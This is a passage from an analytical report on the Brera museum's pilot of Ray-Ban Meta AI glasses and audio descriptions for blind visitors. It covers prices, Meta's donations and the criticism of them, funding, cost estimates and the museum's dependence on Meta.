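| Envision Glasses | AI answers, reading text, video calls | $1,900 to $3,500 |
| OrCam MyEye | Reading text aloud, from a camera clipped to ordinary glasses | Over $4,000 |
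| eSight | An enlarged image on screens close to the eyes | $5,000 to $6,000 |

The prices differ largely because Meta can spread the cost of designing a camera, a chip and an AI assistant over millions of pairs, while a specialist company has to recover its costs from thousands of buyers. But Ray-Ban Meta glasses need a phone, and usually an internet connection, while the OrCam reads text without either. Staff at the RNIB, which offers half-hour demonstrations in London, warn that Ray-Ban Meta glasses do not replace a cane or guide dog.

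Even so, a few hundred euros is a very good price for a device that reads text aloud and leaves the hands free. In *Meta Ray-Bans* (2025), the blind writer Gina Velasquez describes using her glasses to read utility bills. Noreen, a blind Irishwoman who uses the glasses with her husband, calls them "a real talking point in the blind community" in the Carlow Nationalist's *How AI glasses are helping one blind couple*.

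The low price also carries a risk. If cheap glasses from large companies drive specialist makers out of business, blind people will depend on companies where they make up a very small share of customers. When those companies cut costs, the first features they remove could be the ones only blind people need, such as spoken help with aiming the camera.

### Gifts to blind people and to museums

In August 2026 Meta announced a gift of 15,000 pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Vision Ireland, Ireland's national sight-loss charity. According to Meta, this is enough for every blind and visually impaired adult the charity supports (*The Future Is for Everyone*, 2026). Vision Ireland confirms the number and calls the gift the largest corporate donation of assistive technology in the history of the Irish state (*The Meta Glasses Launch*). At Irish shop prices the glasses would be worth €3.7 million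 to €6.7 million, depending on the model, although they presumably cost Meta less.

Meta also pays for the training. Vision Ireland assesses the applicants, teaches them in person to use the glasses and runs a helpdesk for later questions. Recipients therefore have far longer to learn than someone who borrows a pair at Brera for one visit.

Two months earlier, Meta had offered a free pair of AI glasses to every legally blind veteran in the United States, more than 130,000 people, according to Audacy's *Meta donates free Ray-Ban AI glasses to every blind veteran*. The American Council of the Blind, a membership organisation, brings glasses to veterans through its local chapters. It also uses a Meta grant to run demonstrations, give individual support and collect feedback, according to its *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* page.

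EssilorLuxottica's earlier work for blind museum visitors relied on touch rather than AI glasses. EssilorLuxottica's *Eyes on Art* (2024) describes coloured, three-dimensional prints that visitors could touch at an exhibition of the French painter Jean Hélion in Paris. The company then made three tactile versions of works by Cézanne for the Musée Granet in Aix-en-Provence, which showed them from June to October 2025 (EssilorLuxottica, 2025).

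Eyes on Art also awards prizes to Italian cultural sites and shows videos about them on the company's advertising screens in Milan and New York. The videos may help the sites, but they offer little to someone who can't see a screen. The prints would be useful at Brera, which has only three reliefs.

### Publicity for a contested product

Commentators linked the Irish gift to the glasses' reputation. Engadget's *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses to blind and visually impaired* (2026) calls the gift "one way to change the perception of the glasses", but accepts that they could be extremely helpful to people with impaired vision. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta gives 15,000 pairs of AI glasses to vision impaired users*, also expects the gift to soften some of the hostility towards the glasses.

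The harshest critic, Prone (2026), suggests in *Meta glasses deal with Vision Ireland smacks of a desperate bid* that Meta was seeking good publicity. She thinks the charity's chief executive gave Meta a gift of his own by responding so breathlessly to the deal. Kuo (2026), writing for VR.org, points out that the donation is valuable only because of the camera, the part of the glasses people most object to. Blind people are among the most sympathetic users a company could find if it wants the public to accept the camera.

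These writers were discussing Ireland, but in one respect their criticism fits Brera even better. The Irish gift of 15,000 pairs can change thousands of people's daily lives. Brera's ten pairs, lent for a few hours at a time, help far fewer people but still put the product in front of a Caravaggio and into the national press. Punto Informatico linked the two projects for its readers by ending its launch report with a reminder of the Irish gift.

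Disability organisations have been much more positive, and none appears to have publicly criticised the Brera pilot. But several have a stake in the glasses. Vision Ireland received them as a gift, the American Council of the Blind has a grant, the RNIB sells them, and three Italian organisations are partners in Sensing Art. Their support is still some evidence in the glasses' favour, because they know more about blind people's needs than most newspaper columnists do, but the museum should look elsewhere for an independent assessment.

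A mass-market product can be the best affordable aid for many blind people, and its makers can also benefit from being seen to help them. Italian law explicitly allows this kind of exchange. Article 120 of the cultural heritage code defines sponsorship as a contribution of money, goods or services that also promotes the giver's name, image or products. The question is therefore whether the museum gets enough in return for lending its name and rooms to two large companies.

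### Who pays?

The launch coverage contains no budget. Finestre sull'Arte describes the project as "sponsored by" Meta, EssilorLuxottica and Grande Brera, but that may translate the Italian *promosso* ("promoted"), which does not show who paid. The companies probably supplied the ten pairs of glasses. It is unclear who paid for the recognition software and any phones the museum lends, or, if the people accompanying visitors are staff, who pays them.

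The best-documented contributions came from people outside both companies. Lions clubs and other associations paid for the texts, Ferradini read them for free, and the validators and Be My Eyes callers are volunteers. The education department of the Pinacoteca, a state museum, helped write the texts. If the companies supplied only the hardware and software, they put their names on a service whose most valuable part already existed.

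Public-contract rules could make some of the missing figures public. Italian public bodies generally have to publish a notice for at least 30 days before they agree a sponsorship worth more than €40,000. Ten pairs of glasses are worth far less than that, but custom software could exceed it.

### Eight paintings and ten pairs of glasses

Brera probably displays between 400 and 600 works, so the eight in the pilot are 1.3% to 2% of what a sighted visitor can see. The museum receives roughly half a million visitors a year. If each pair of glasses were lent out twice a day, they could serve 6,000 of those visitors, or 1.2%.

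Ten pairs may still be enough for some time. If 300,000 Italians are blind, they make up about 0.5% of the population. If they visited Brera as often as everyone else, they would make about 2,500 visits a year, or eight or nine a day. Lopes, reporting from the Florence congress, gave an estimate of 1.5 million potential users of smart glasses. At the same rate, they would make about 12,700 visits a year, or 42 a day, and the museum would need 21 pairs. Actual demand is probably lower than either figure suggests, because a museum of paintings has had little to offer people who can't see them.

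Accompanying visitors would cost far more than buying glasses. If museum staff spent two hours with each of 2,500 visitors a year, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. If visitors bring a friend instead, the museum saves that time, but people with nobody to bring are left out. A safe way for people to visit alone would therefore do more for growth than another ten pairs of glasses.

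### What would 50 more texts take?

The Pinacoteca di Brera already has a procedure for writing more descriptions, but it takes people's time. The texts for the Caravaggio and the Ceruti average about 1,500 words and 11 minutes of audio, including the history and biography. Fifty more of that length would total about 75,000 words and nine hours of audio. The estimate below assumes that volunteers test only the morphological descriptions, as they appear to do now.

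| Task | Assumption for each painting | Total for 50 paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Research, writing and revision by the museum and ANS | 30 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Validation | Five volunteers for each of two drafts, 15 minutes each | 125 hours |
| Reading, recording and editing | 3 hours | 150 hours |
| Reference photos and spoken directions | 2 hours | 100 hours |
| **Total** | **37.5 hours** | **1,875 hours** |

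This is a little more than a year's full-time work for one person. The 30 hours for writing each text is a guess, and it affects the total more than anything else in the table. If each text took 60 hours, the total would rise to 3,375 hours, or about two years' work. AI drafts could reduce the writing time, provided that people checked them.

At €25 an hour for everyone except the volunteers, the first estimate comes to about €44,000. That is almost ten times the price of ten pairs of glasses, but less than EssilorLuxottica's average revenue per minute. At the pace of the first eight texts, 50 more would take about 38 years. If a sponsor paid for one text a month, all 50 could be finished in a little over four years.

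The museum would also need new validators for each draft of a painting's description, because those who tested the first draft have already seen the painting. Fifty paintings would require 500 readings, but each volunteer could work on many paintings. With a pool of 20 volunteers, each would spend just over six hours reading 25 texts.

More paintings would also make the spoken directions harder to organise. Visitors can hear all eight morphological descriptions in under an hour, but 58 would take more than six hours, so they would have to choose. If they could go from any painting to any other, the museum would need *n*(*n* − 1) sets of directions for *n* paintings, which is 56 for eight paintings and 3,306 for 58.

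Directions from room to room would be much more practical. If the 38 rooms formed a single chain, the museum could record 74 tracks for walking between neighbouring rooms in either direction, and two for each painting, one from each doorway. That makes 190 tracks for 58 paintings. The phone would still need to detect which room the visitor was in, for example using Bluetooth beacons like those at the Warhol museum.

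### What could another museum reuse?

Crespi said at the launch that Brera was available to help other museums develop the project, according to il Giornale. The newspaper doesn't name any museum that had accepted, and none appears to have publicly accepted since. The offer has no published terms, so it is unclear whether Brera would provide advice, software or access to its partners.

Other museums could begin with the descriptions, which need no agreement with Meta. The Castello Sforzesco in Milan and the Sansevero Chapel in Naples already use DescriVedendo, according to Design for All's *Descrivedendo* profile. So does the Cenacolo Vinciano, the museum in Milan that houses Leonardo's *Last Supper*. Its educational staff develop the texts with support from ANS, according to the museum's *Descrivedendo* page. But most of its visitors come for one wall painting, so it has little use for a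 camera that tells paintings apart.

The table shows what another museum could take from Brera, and what Brera could keep if Meta withdrew.

| Part of the service | Another museum | Brera without Meta |
|---|---|---|
| DescriVedendo method | Can use it with help from ANS | Keeps it |
| Texts and recordings | Has to make its own, but can use Brera's as examples | Keeps them on its website and on phones |
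| Reference photos | Has to take its own | Keeps them if it holds copies |
| Spoken directions | Has to plan and record its own | Keeps them |
| Museum app | Could adapt it, if the owner of the code agrees | Keeps the phone version |
| Recognition through the glasses | Needs the software and Meta's permission to use the camera | Probably loses it |
| Meta AI | Gets it with the glasses, where Meta offers it | Loses it |
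| Be My Eyes | Can let visitors use it for free | Visitors can still call from a phone |

A museum that already has DescriVedendo texts could set up the rest fairly quickly, but any other museum would first need months to write and test them. For a painting on loan, though, it could reuse the certified description and would only have to change the spoken directions.

### If Meta changed or ended the service

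Meta can change how the museum's glasses work through remote software updates. According to Kuo, in July 2026 it issued a compulsory update that stops the camera from working if someone has tampered with the recording light. This is a sensible protection for bystanders, but if the light on a borrowed pair broke by accident and the software mistook the damage for tampering, the wearer could no longer use the glasses to identify a painting. The museum should test a pair in front of all eight works after every update, which would take less than an hour.

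The hardware changes quickly too. The companies launched a cheaper range in June 2026 and unveiled further models in September (ABC Bourse, *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées*, 2026). The museum may have to mix generations of glasses as pairs break or their batteries wear out. If each pair lasted three years, replacing all ten would cost about €1,500 a year, which is manageable. Fixing an app that worked on one model but not on the next would cost more.

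Museums and disabled people have already seen a large company abandon camera glasses. In March 2023, Google stopped selling Google Glass, which Manchester Art Gallery had tested a decade earlier, and it ended support that September. Envision had built its first glasses for blind people on Google's hardware and had to look for other hardware for later models.

Brera would lose much less than Envision did, because its recordings and phone app don't depend on the glasses. The glasses might still work as ordinary Bluetooth headphones. *Descrivedendo* says the method's written descriptions are easy to convert, so partially sighted people could also read them in large print and blind people in braille.

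The museum can limit its dependence on Meta further through its contract. It should own the recordings, directions and reference photos outright, have the right to use the recognition software with other companies' glasses, and receive at least a year's notice before the service ends. These terms would be much easier to negotiate while the glasses are a pilot that both companies want to show off than after Brera has added 58 paintings to the system.
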